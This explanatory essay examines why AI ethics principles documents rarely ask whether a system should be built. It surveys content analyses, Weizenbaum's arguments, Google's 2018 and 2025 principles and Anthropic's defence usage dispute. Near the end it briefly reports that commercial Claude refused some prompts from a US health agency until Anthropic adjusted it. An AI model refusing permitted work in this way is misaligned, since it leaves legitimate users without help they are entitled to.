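# Why AI Principles Documents Rarely Ask Whether a System Should Be Built

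## Principles documents, and the difference between whether and how

A principles document is a published statement of the values or rules that an organisation thinks should guide artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, armed forces, ministries, international bodies, professional associations and advocacy groups have issued them, and most have no legal force. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes their common purpose as guiding "the ethical development, deployment, and governance of AI". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found five values in more than half of the texts they read: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. A company might promise to test its products for bias, for example, or a government might promise to explain automated decisions to the people they affect.

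AI principles documents vary widely in form. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) found documents ranging from a one-page code to strategies of more than a hundred pages. A follow-up study, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), counted codes, principles, frameworks, guidelines and policy strategies as part of the genre. It mostly excluded laws, industry standards, speeches, opinion articles and academic research, to focus on texts that represented an organisation with some authority.

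### The wave of 2016 to 2020

A few texts appeared before 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) lists the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, under 2016, and the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, under 2017. Its entries for 2018 include Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Sony, OpenAI and a committee of the British House of Lords. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly compilation of data on AI, also puts the peak in 2018 for technology companies and for several British, European and Australian government agencies. By its count, companies had published more of these documents by 2020 than any other kind of organisation. Schiff and colleagues put governments first, probably because they also counted national AI strategies with a substantial section on ethics.

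Jobin and colleagues link the timing of these documents to public fears about lost jobs, misuse, bias and systems that nobody would be accountable for. Governments and international bodies responded by appointing expert committees, and companies that depended on AI wrote their own documents. In a 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues sort the possible motives into six: doing good for society, gaining an economic or political advantage, planning inside the organisation, influencing the world outside it (including by publishing voluntary rules to head off a law), looking responsible, and looking like a leader. The wish to look like a leader is easy to see in national strategies. Mexico's government, for example, took pride in being among the first ten countries to have one. But the researchers had no systematic way to tell stated motives from real ones, so their list does not show how common each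 motive was.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that principles documents have changed how anyone designs AI systems, though it bases that judgement on Mittelstadt's 2019 paper. The documents are still a good public record of which questions their authors thought worth answering.

### Whether and how

Suppose a city's police want software to compare the faces of people passing street cameras with a list of suspects. In tests, the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people from one ethnic group and 1 in 100 from another. This is clearly unfair, and engineers can try to fix it by collecting more photographs of the second group, retraining the software, and testing it again. Suppose this works and the rate falls to 1 in 1,000 for everyone.

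The engineers have now answered a question about how to build the system, but they have not addressed whether to build it. A resident who thinks the police should not be able to follow anyone they choose across town still has the same objection. To that resident, the repair may even have made matters worse, since the police can now track everyone equally well.

The two questions do affect each other. If 200,000 people pass the cameras each day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means 200 false alarms a day, and the city council might turn the system down for that reason alone. So poor accuracy can be a reason not to build the system, and good accuracy only removes that reason.

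The question of whether a system is fair could crowd out the question of whether to build it, because fairness can be measured. The AI Index team were surprised at how little data they could find on the ethics of AI. One of the few sources they found was a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of face recognition performance, with a focus on bias. They added that policymakers find it easier to manage what they can measure. Schiff and colleagues found in 2021 that company documents tend to stress problems, such as bias and transparency, that have "ostensible technical fixes". Jobin and colleagues report a harsher charge, that companies use principles to "render a social problem technical". In the invented city, the engineers could have done this without intending to, by fixing the problem they knew how to fix.

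### Where a "no" can fall

A refusal can be broad or narrow, and it can come early or late. The broadest kind covers a whole technology, as when someone opposes developing face recognition for any purpose. Someone else may refuse only one application, rejecting software that picks people out of a crowd but accepting software that unlocks its owner's phone. A council may refuse only its own project and have no view on what other cities do. A developer may finish the system, dislike the test results and refuse to release it, or the police may stop using it after a year.

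Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, distinguish non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one, whether before or after release. They treat neither as good or bad in itself, since an organisation can drop a well-designed system that would have helped people. They also note how little research exists on the decision to build. Most studies of abandoned AI start from systems that had already been deployed.

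A ban on using a technology leaves companies free to keep building it. If a city council forbids its police to run face recognition on street cameras, the company that makes the software can still improve it and sell it to another city, a shopping centre or a foreign government. If a later council repeals the rule, the police can buy the finished product immediately. A ban on building has to bind the makers and take effect before there is a product to buy. Bans on use can also end development, but only if they leave the company with too few customers to make continuing worthwhile. An organisation that promises not to "deploy" a system is therefore promising less than one that promises not to "develop" it.

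### Four grades of document

Principles documents differ in how far they go towards addressing whether to build a system. They fall into four grades, illustrated with invented examples.

| Grade | What the authors do | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Take building for granted | "We will make our AI systems fair, secure and easy to understand." |
| Mention | Name not building or not deploying as an option, but set no rule | "Teams should bear in mind that AI is sometimes the wrong tool." |
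| Exclusion list | Name applications that they will not pursue or want banned | "We will not develop AI that identifies people in public places without their consent." |
| Decision gate | Set a point at which a named decider applies stated criteria and can refuse a project | "Before any AI project receives money, the review board must reject it if a less intrusive method would do the job." |

The grade describes only the document's text. A company may turn down bad projects every month even though its principles never address whether to build a system, and a board with a well-written procedure for refusing projects may never have refused one.

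An exclusion list settles some cases in advance. Google's from 2018 is the best-known example. Such a list is quick to apply and easy for outsiders to check, but it does not help with applications that nobody foresaw when it was written. A decision gate can catch those, but it relies on somebody's judgement at the time. One document can include both. A hospital might rule out AI that decides by itself to withdraw treatment, and send every other proposal to a committee that can refuse it.

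A gate has five parts, and a weakness in any of them can leave a review that looks like a gate and never stops anything. In the city with the cameras they might go like this:

1. What triggers it. Any request to buy or build software that identifies people from images. If the police may judge for themselves whether their project counts, a department in a hurry will find that it doesn't.
2. When it falls. Before the city signs a contract, a refusal costs some staff time. Two years later it costs the whole budget, and somebody has to explain where the money went.
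3. The criteria. "The project must be responsible" rules nothing out. "No less intrusive method would find the same suspects" can turn out to be false, and then the project fails.
4. Who decides. It has to be a named person or body with the power to refuse. An ethics adviser whom the police chief can overrule is not the decider. The police chief is.
5. What follows a "no". The work stops, the money goes back, and the police cannot submit the same proposal next month under another name. If a "no" merely sends the team away to write a plan for reducing the harm, the review was about how all along.

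An impact assessment is a structured review of a proposed system's likely effects. By this test, it is a gate only if somebody has the authority to refuse the project based on its findings, however long and careful the assessment is.

### Older statements of the question

Computer scientists were arguing about whether some systems should be built long before anyone published AI principles. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and turning them into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how people quickly became emotionally involved with the program, which startled Weizenbaum.

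By 1972 Weizenbaum was tired of the way his colleagues wrote about computers' effects on society. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he outlined the typical essay, which begins with the good that computers have done, cautions about some problems, gives an assurance that better technology will fix them, and ends with a plea for more research. The dangers in such an essay all concern how systems are built, rather than whether they should be built.

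In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum considered whether some tasks should be given to computers at all. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but held that "they ought not be given such tasks". He wrote that they might even decide correctly in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that the limits of what computers should do are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage at length.

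That passage contains two arguments. One is that nobody now knows how to make a computer wise, so nobody should now give it tasks that demand wisdom. Better machines could in principle meet that objection. The other concerns the grounds on which a machine decides, and greater accuracy does not address it, just as equal error rates did not address the resident's objection to the cameras.

In a hostile review, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, listed among the book's main points that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, disputed much of the review but accepted this: "Yes, that is genuinely a main point of the book." The two disagreed about machine psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders,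 and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he doubted that a treatment with this effect should be called a cure. Their disagreement was about what counts as success. If relieving symptoms is enough, whether to build the program depends only on how well it works. Weizenbaum thought the treatment itself could do harm that no measure of symptoms would detect. He presented this as a belief that others might understand and still reject, and he had no evidence from patients to support it.

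Weizenbaum did try to state general criteria. In an essay summarised by the blogger Stephen Downes, he named two kinds of computer application to reject. The first were those that ought to disgust any civilised person even to contemplate, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer. The second were those with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, and his example was automatic speech recognition, which now comes with every smartphone. Downes finds this part of the argument weak, and he seems right to, because almost any successful technology has such effects and the test would rule out far too much. Weizenbaum's underlying worry was more specific. In his reply to McCarthy, he predicted that governments and other large organisations would use speech recognition for snooping, and cited newspaper reports that the US National Security Agency was already sorting intercepted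 cables by computer. He also admitted that his judgements had no moral force except on himself, which left each scientist to decide by conscience whether to build a system.

In 2011, Baumer and Silberman, who worked on human–computer interaction, applied the question to ordinary projects. Their paper, *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, argued that researchers should value a finding that they should not design something as much as they value ideas for new designs. They were explicit that they meant "whether the system should be built at all", not whether to leave out a few features.

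They proposed three questions. The first is whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work as well. Their example was a proposal to fill a garden with temperature sensors to show where tomatoes would grow best, which a gardener could learn by asking the neighbours. The second is whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. Churchgoers who saw a design for a note-taking device worried that using it would disturb the "inner stillness" of worship. The third is whether the technology solves the actual problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol car, but it leaves out the pollution from the battery and does little to suggest buying a bicycle instead.

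The same questions apply to the city with the cameras. Would more officers on the street work as well? Would tracking every resident do more harm than the crimes it helps to solve? Has the city replaced the problem of unsafe streets with the easier one of matching faces to a list? The answers don't depend on whether the error rate is equal across groups.

Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves and did not oppose technology. One of their closing recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building". They were writing for researchers, who can often drop a project on their own authority and publish the reasons. An engineer at a company who asks the same three questions about a product, and gets a bad answer to each, still needs someone with the power to cancel it.

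## What the surveys of AI principles counted

Several teams of researchers have compared principles documents. Most counted how many documents mention values such as privacy or fairness. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) instead examined what the drafters of seven well-known statements had left open to debate and what they had taken for granted. This led the three researchers to the question of whether a system should be built at all.

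### Seven statements read closely

Greene and colleagues begin with several disputes, one of which is a real version of the argument over the street cameras. Researchers had shown that face recognition software did badly on people of colour, especially Black people. Microsoft responded by advertising its work on accuracy across skin tones, which addressed how to build the software. The technologist Nabil Hassein questioned whether anyone should build it, asking "whose interests would truly be served" by software that could reliably identify Black people.

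The seven statements came from a mixed group:

- the Partnership on AI
- OpenAI
- the Center for Humane Technology, which former technology company insiders founded
- FATML, a research community that works on fairness and accountability in machine learning
- the Montréal Declaration, by academics and industry practitioners in that city
- the Toronto Declaration, by human rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now
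- Axon, a supplier of police equipment formerly called Taser, which had set up an AI ethics board

The oldest dates from December 2015 and the newest from May 2018.

The researchers used frame analysis, a method for studying what a text selects and what it leaves out, and so which problems and solutions come to look like common sense. The lead author went through the statements and tagged passages, making up the tags along the way. A passage that drew attention to somebody's academic credentials got the tag "expertise", for instance, which later split into technical and legal expertise. The other two authors reviewed the results and sometimes sent passages back for another look. They ended up with seven themes:

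1. Universal concerns, objectively measured: AI affects everybody, and its harms can be measured.
2. Expert oversight: technical experts, with some help from lawyers, should identify the problems and fix them.
3. Values-driven determinism: AI is coming regardless, yet the people who make it are responsible for the values in it.
4. Design as the locus of ethical scrutiny: design decisions need ethical attention, and business decisions get much less.
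5. Better building: the ethical response to a bad system is a better system.
6. Stakeholder-driven legitimacy: wide consultation makes a project ethical, even if the people consulted cannot change it.
7. Machine translation: an ethical system is one whose workings people can see and understand.

Nobody needs to ask whether a system should exist if AI is coming regardless and the remedy for a bad system is a better one. Greene and colleagues concluded that ethical debate in these texts is "largely limited to appropriate design and implementation". They also noticed that the drafters phrased calls to do something new as moral duties, but calls to refrain from something as suggestions at most.

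They found only one passage that hints at not building a system, and it is in the Toronto Declaration. The declaration advises companies to "consider not deploying" a machine learning system if an assessment finds that the risk of discrimination or another rights violation is too high or cannot be reduced. This counts as a mention on the four-grade scale. The advice does not specify what level of risk is too high or who decides. A company could comply by briefly considering whether to stop and then carrying on. Because the advice concerns deployment, the company could also finish the system and keep it for later.

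Greene and colleagues write that no statement offers "not building" as an alternative. This is slightly too strong, because shortly before, they cite a promise by the members of the Partnership on AI to oppose "the development and use" of any AI that would breach human rights or international conventions, and call it the Partnership's only red line. The promise covers development as well as use, so it belongs with the exclusion lists, even if it is so broad that the members could argue about almost any real case.

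Still, they quote nothing close to a decision gate. The most obvious candidate was Axon's standing board, which included AI researchers and police officials, but the company's chief executive explained that the board had no veto over Axon's plans.

The study covered only seven texts, most of them from organisations of technologists and technology firms, and one person did the first round of coding. The sample also closed just before Google published its principles, which included an exclusion list. Because the sample is so small, however, readers can check any claim about what is missing by reading all the texts.

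### Five larger surveys and their code lists

The larger surveys are content analyses, in which researchers read a set of documents against a list of topics, called codes, and count how many documents contain each one. Jobin and colleagues, whose five most common values appeared at the start, carried out one of the first, on 84 documents. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines, and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) covered 36 documents. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) summarised a review of 47 guidelines that Attard-Frost wrote with Andrés De los Ríos and Deneille Walters. The largest of the five surveys, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), covered 200 documents from 37 countries.

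| Survey | Documents | What the researchers coded | Nearest thing to "do not build" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 ethical principles | "Precaution" and "prevention", within the principle of avoiding harm |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 issues | "Dual-use problem, military, AI arms race" (8 of 22 guidelines) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes | No theme, but a remark that few government documents contain restrictions or prohibitions |
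| Attard-Frost | 47 | Fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, in business practices as well as algorithms | Business decisions |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles and four ways of classifying documents | Legally binding rules, which include prohibitions (4.5% of documents) |

No list in the table has an entry for not building a system, though a reader could easily mistake some of the nearest entries for one.

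Jobin and colleagues put precaution and prevention in the same group as safety, security and bodily integrity, and 60 of their 84 documents mention something from the group. Because a promise to protect a database from hackers is enough to count, the figure doesn't show how many drafters considered not building a system. The researchers report that where drafters accepted that some damage might be unavoidable, they recommended assessing the risk, reducing it, mitigating it and settling who would be liable. The reported recommendations don't include dropping the project. Some documents do advise refraining from something, but the advice concerns collecting and spreading personal data without informed consent.

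Hagendorff's entry on military matters has a similar problem, because a guideline could be counted for discussing an arms race without objecting to any weapon. Hagendorff's discussion of what the guidelines omit comes closer to the question of whether a system should be built. None of the guidelines dealt in detail with where algorithms make better or worse decisions than people do, which anyone deciding whether to automate a task would want to know.

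Hagendorff also found that the Montréal Declaration and a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group, prohibit using AI to impose a particular way of life on people. Greene and colleagues reported no such rule in the Montréal Declaration. They had probably read an earlier version, since their sample closed in May 2018 and they describe a text that posed questions to its readers.

The only code in the table that explicitly covers prohibitions is the one for binding rules in Corrêa and colleagues' survey. Their 4.5% is nine documents, and their figures for government documents imply that all nine came from governments. But the code combines prohibitions with mandatory requirements, so it counts a rule that makes companies test their software the same as a rule that bans it. It doesn't count a company's voluntary promise never to build something. Corrêa and colleagues observe that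 existing laws and regulations "do not focus on restricting the development of these systems", but they give no count for this.

Attard-Frost and two co-authors chose the subject closest to the question of whether to build a system, since starting a project is a business decision. They found that drafters of guidelines concentrate on the decisions that algorithms make and say far too little about the political and economic effects of business practices. This fits what Greene and colleagues noticed about business decisions in the seven statements they studied. But fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency are mostly standards for how a company conducts its business. A company could decide openly and name the person responsible, yet still approve every project it considered.

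### Why a missing code gives no number

None of these surveys counted how many documents mention not building a system, and the lack of a figure doesn't mean that none do. The surveys therefore don't support a statement such as "only 5% of AI principles mention not building", or even "hardly any do".

The surveys missed some of the limits that documents set on what should be deployed. Jobin and colleagues had the Toronto Declaration in their sample and cite it for transparency, discrimination, audits and redress, but not in their passage on preventing harm. Corrêa and colleagues mention it as an example of a document with an unusually full definition of discrimination. Neither paper mentions the declaration's sentence about not deploying. Jobin and Hagendorff both had Google's principles in their samples, but neither had a code for exclusion lists.

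Two of the surveys also had rules that would have screened out rare topics. Hagendorff marked an issue as present only if a guideline discussed it in at least one full paragraph, with an exception for very short guidelines. A single sentence like the one in the Toronto Declaration would normally not have counted. Corrêa and colleagues started with a list of principles from earlier studies and added a new one only if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit an existing category. A principle of not building harmful systems that appeared in eight documents would not have been added. If it had appeared in 20, they might well have filed it under avoiding harm.

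Hagendorff excluded texts that dealt with only one or a few aspects of AI, and Fjeld and colleagues excluded those about a single application, such as face recognition. These exclusions were reasonable for comparing general principles, but a group that wants to stop face recognition will usually write about face recognition. The excluded texts are therefore among the most likely places to find the claim that a system should not be built.

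The five surveys are also not independent of one another. In April 2019 AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation, launched a public inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues, who give its size as 167 documents, used it as one of their two main sources. Hagendorff used it to check for gaps and found three more guidelines. The five samples add up to 389 documents, but many documents appear in more than one sample. AlgorithmWatch describes its inventory as a slice of a much larger landscape.

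The lack of a code for not building a system is some evidence, though weak, that passages about it are rare. Jobin and colleagues created their categories after one researcher had tagged everything relevant in the 84 documents, 3,457 tags in all. If passages about not building had been common, someone would probably have noticed and named them. The evidence is weak because the researchers were looking for ethical principles, and only 1,180 of the tags concerned those. Not building is a decision rather than a value, so a coder sorting text into values has to put it under the value it serves or leave it out of the table.

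The surveys' purpose probably explains what they counted better than any of their rules do. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* notes that scholars who tried to make sense of the many guidelines mainly looked for where they converge. That approach can show that most drafters care about privacy, but it is a poor way to find a principle that only a few of them wrote down. Closer reading would help, but *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022), which covers 70 documents from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations, gives the scarcity of systematic work of that kind as its motive.

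### Whether the open data would allow a count

Corrêa and colleagues released their data, but no combination of its fields could be used to count the documents that ask whether a system should be built. The researchers recorded where each document came from, who issued it and when, how long it is, which principles it contains and how its drafters described them. They also added their four classifications, an abstract and a link.

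A researcher could search the abstracts and descriptions for words like "ban" or "refrain". This would find some cases quickly, but it would miss any sentence that the original team left out of its paraphrase, and the treatment of the Toronto Declaration suggests that sentences about banning or refraining are the ones likely to be left out. The links are more useful because a small team could use them to reread the documents in a few weeks and check which ones ask whether a system should be built.

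The new readers would have to decide in advance what counts. They should record "consider not deploying" as a mention and "we will not develop" as part of an exclusion list, in separate columns. At least two people should grade every document independently. In the second phase of the original survey, one team member reviewed all 200 documents and took doubtful cases to the rest of the team. This kept the coding consistent but left nobody to catch a sentence the reviewer overlooked.

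Even then, the result would mostly describe early documents, because 129 of the 200 date from 2017 to 2019. The team also included only texts available in languages its members could read, and just one of the 200 comes from India.

### Toolkits that start after the decision

Principles are abstract, so companies and researchers have built tools such as software, checklists and worksheets to help teams apply them. The principles documents themselves rarely include such tools. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools in only 2% of their sample.

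Hagendorff lists several software tools for finding or reducing bias, among them AI Fairness 360, the What-If Tool and Fairness Flow. These tools need data or a trained model, and by the time a team has either, somebody has usually approved the project and begun paying for it. A team could fill in a worksheet earlier, since that doesn't require a model. But the FATML principles, which come with a social impact statement for developers and product managers, include advice that presupposes a model, namely to plan how to explain the algorithm's decisions and to consider using a model that people can interpret directly.

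Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined 27 toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023). They compared the ethical work the designers envisioned with the help the toolkits provide, and found little guidance on handling power and hierarchy inside an organisation. This gap may be minor for someone trying to fix a biased dataset, but it matters more to someone who has concluded that the product should not exist, because most of their task is getting a superior to agree. Kawakami and colleagues, who study how public agencies weigh AI proposals, say that most toolkits assume the decision to develop has already been made.

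An experiment on codes of ethics has a similar gap. Hagendorff describes a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues, who presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with ethical scenarios. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, but it made no statistically significant difference to their answers. The scenarios that Hagendorff lists covered reporting problems, collecting user data, intellectual property, code quality, honesty to customers, and managing time and staff, but not turning down a project. The result suggests that a code may do little to change how developers work, but it leaves open whether a clear rule against building something would have led any of them to refuse.

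## Company principles

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not design or deploy, and it dropped the list in February 2025. Comparing the two versions of its AI principles shows how much the list ruled out and which parts Google gave up.

### Project Maven and the 2018 list

Google's AI principles came out of a dispute over a single contract, under which the company developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military as part of Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Pichai published the principles days later (AP, 2018).

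Google had not yet published any AI principles that its staff could invoke against Maven, and they won the argument by protesting and leaving. Google had already built the technology, so they got it to abandon the work but did not prevent the development.

Google's new principles set out seven objectives, most of which concern how to build AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and designing for privacy. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, which is more than most drafters promised. A separate section, "AI applications we will not pursue", listed four classes of application for which Google undertook not to "design or deploy" AI. The promise therefore covered making a system as well as using one, though how much it excluded depends on the qualifiers attached to those classes.

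The first class was technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The word "overall" means that a system that injures some people and helps many more can be allowed. Google said in the next sentence that it would go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This class therefore excludes no particular application and leaves Google to weigh the benefits and risks itself.

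The second class was weapons, along with other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. Software that aims a gun is clearly banned. Software that plans fuel deliveries to the front line also helps an army injure people, but not directly, so it is allowed. Project Maven is hard to classify. If officers use the analysed footage to choose whom to strike, a critic can say that the software directly facilitates injury. Google could answer that the software's principal purpose was to sort through video, and that people made every later decision. The wording supports either reading, which is odd in a rule that Google published days after giving up that contract. Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, but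 did not mention drone footage.

The third class was technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Under this wording, the resident who objected to street cameras in the invented city would have to show that other countries reject the practice. If police forces in a dozen countries already run such cameras, a supplier can argue that the norm allows them. The test therefore gives less protection against a kind of surveillance as it becomes more common.

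The last class was technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Whether a technology falls into this class depends on its purpose, and few customers state an unlawful purpose when they order a system. For example, a hiring tool may end up rejecting women even though its purpose, hiring people, is lawful.

Reporters disagreed about how much Google had given up. AP's headline said the company had ruled out AI for weapons or surveillance, while Kelleher's called the pledge vague. Kelleher's description was closer to the pledge's wording. Still, an engineer asked to design a gun turret that picks its own human targets could have refused by pointing to a published sentence, and a manager would have had trouble arguing back. Because Google did not say who would decide harder cases or at what stage, the 2018 text was an exclusion list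 and fell well short of a decision gate.

### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the list of exclusions in its 2018 text with three principles: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, does not mention the list or its removal.

Google did give reasons for revising the principles as a whole. It wrote that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology as pervasive as mobile phones. It also said that it now understood AI's potential and risks better, and that other bodies, including the G7 group of large economies and the International Organization for Standardization, had published frameworks that companies could share. Finally, it described a global competition for leadership in AI. It said that democracies should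 lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should cooperate on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Most of these reasons support rewriting a list but don't obviously support having none. If AI is now everywhere, there are more applications that somebody might want to exclude, and a better understanding of the risks should make them easier to identify. Shared frameworks would replace the list only if they had exclusions of their own. The competition argument does bear on whether to build, because if a rival state will make the weapon anyway, a refusal by a company in a democracy may leave its own side worse off. But Google didn't make that argument about weapons. It made a general statement about leadership and left readers to connect it with the missing list.

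A better defence, which Google only hinted at when it called AI "a general-purpose technology", is that a list of excluded applications suits a company that makes applications, while much of what Google now makes is general models. The same model can summarise a contract, read an X-ray and describe what is in a photograph taken from a drone. It was not designed as a weapon, so a rule about technologies whose "principal purpose" is injury does not cover it. This is a serious point, but Google had already recognised it in 2018. The seventh of the old objectives included a promise to consider whether the company was providing general tools, integrating them for a customer or developing something custom. The 2025 post keeps a version of that promise, to consider whether a job needs "bespoke research and development". An exclusion list still applies to custom work, and Google could have kept one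 for that.

Google's *AI Principles*, the full text of the new version, keeps some form of two of the four classes, the two most open to interpretation. The weighing exercise is almost unchanged: Google will develop and deploy AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". In 2018, human rights and international law were grounds for not pursuing a technology. Now they are among the things that human oversight and "due diligence" should align with while Google pursues it, although in the blog post Google also promises that its research and applications will stay consistent with them. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" appear in neither the principles nor the post, so the two classes that named a recognisable kind of product have no replacement.

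Google's 2025 text counts as a mention, because a commitment to build where the benefits outweigh the risks implies not building where they don't. A stricter reader could grade it silent, because Google never says it would turn anything down and the commitment appears under the heading "Bold innovation". The wording was still in force on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, recorded it in the entry *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*.

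The change also showed how easily a company can withdraw such a list. Google needed nobody's agreement, and had reserved the right to change it in 2018 by writing that it was willing to adapt its approach. Customers, employees and governments that had relied on the promise had no way to enforce it.

Google has since become a regular supplier of AI to the US defence department. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini was already on the department's general AI portal when two competitors joined it at the end of August. Neither fact shows that Google has done anything the old list would have forbidden. A general model that helps staff officers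 write reports would have passed in 2018 too, so the old list did little to restrict this kind of business even before the revision.

### Refusing to build and restricting the customer

A company that makes general models but wants to keep them out of some uses has to restrict what its customers do with them. Google's 2025 post briefly touches on this. After describing the new principles, Google noted that its product policies and terms of use, which bind users, contain prohibitions, and gave illegal use of its services as the example.

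A rule about how customers may use a product is easy to confuse with a promise not to build it, because both can use the same wording. In a company's principles, "no mass surveillance" can mean that the company will not make surveillance software, but in its terms of use the phrase means only that customers promise not to use the software that way.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has had the most public dispute over a limit on what a customer may do. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy that customers agree to.

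Some layers come closer than others to a refusal to build. A company that trains a model to decline a task has, in a sense, declined to build a model that does it. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. A usage policy is the furthest from a refusal to build, because it leaves the software unchanged and relies on the customer to comply.

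For defence work, Anthropic relied on its usage policy. A monitoring safeguard in the government version of Claude recorded risk scores, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The policy for defence users was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the department used the model.

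| Text | Version | Deciding passage | Whom it binds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's principles | 7 June 2018 | "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas" | Google | Exclusion list |
| Google's principles | 4 February 2025 | "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Google | Mention |
| Anthropic's usage policy for US defence work | In force in January 2026 | "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" | The customer | Off the scale, since it limits use only |

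The table includes these texts because they are prominent. Three texts from two companies are too few to show how common each grade is in the industry. The grades are judgements about wording, and the companies might not accept them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

The US defence department, which the present administration calls the Department of War, did not object to the two exceptions at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. But in autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI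 services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, none of whom would ever "hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from sensitive procurement. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

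Amodei refused in public on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different kinds of reasons for the two exceptions, a distinction that also ran through Weizenbaum's 1976 argument. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance itself, as "incompatible with democratic values". The law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered records of a person's movements, browsing and associations into a complete picture of their life, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse.

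Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, because the technology was not ready. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, and the department had not accepted. The objection therefore addresses how to build an autonomous weapon rather than whether to build one, and it would no longer apply once the models were reliable and the guardrails existed.

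Both exceptions have qualifiers, as Google's classes did. Amodei supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the surveillance limit protects only Americans, and other people depend on other rules. He described partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, as vital to the defence of democracy. A drone that finds its own targets but waits for an operator to approve each one would fall outside the exception, even if the operator takes only two seconds to approve it.

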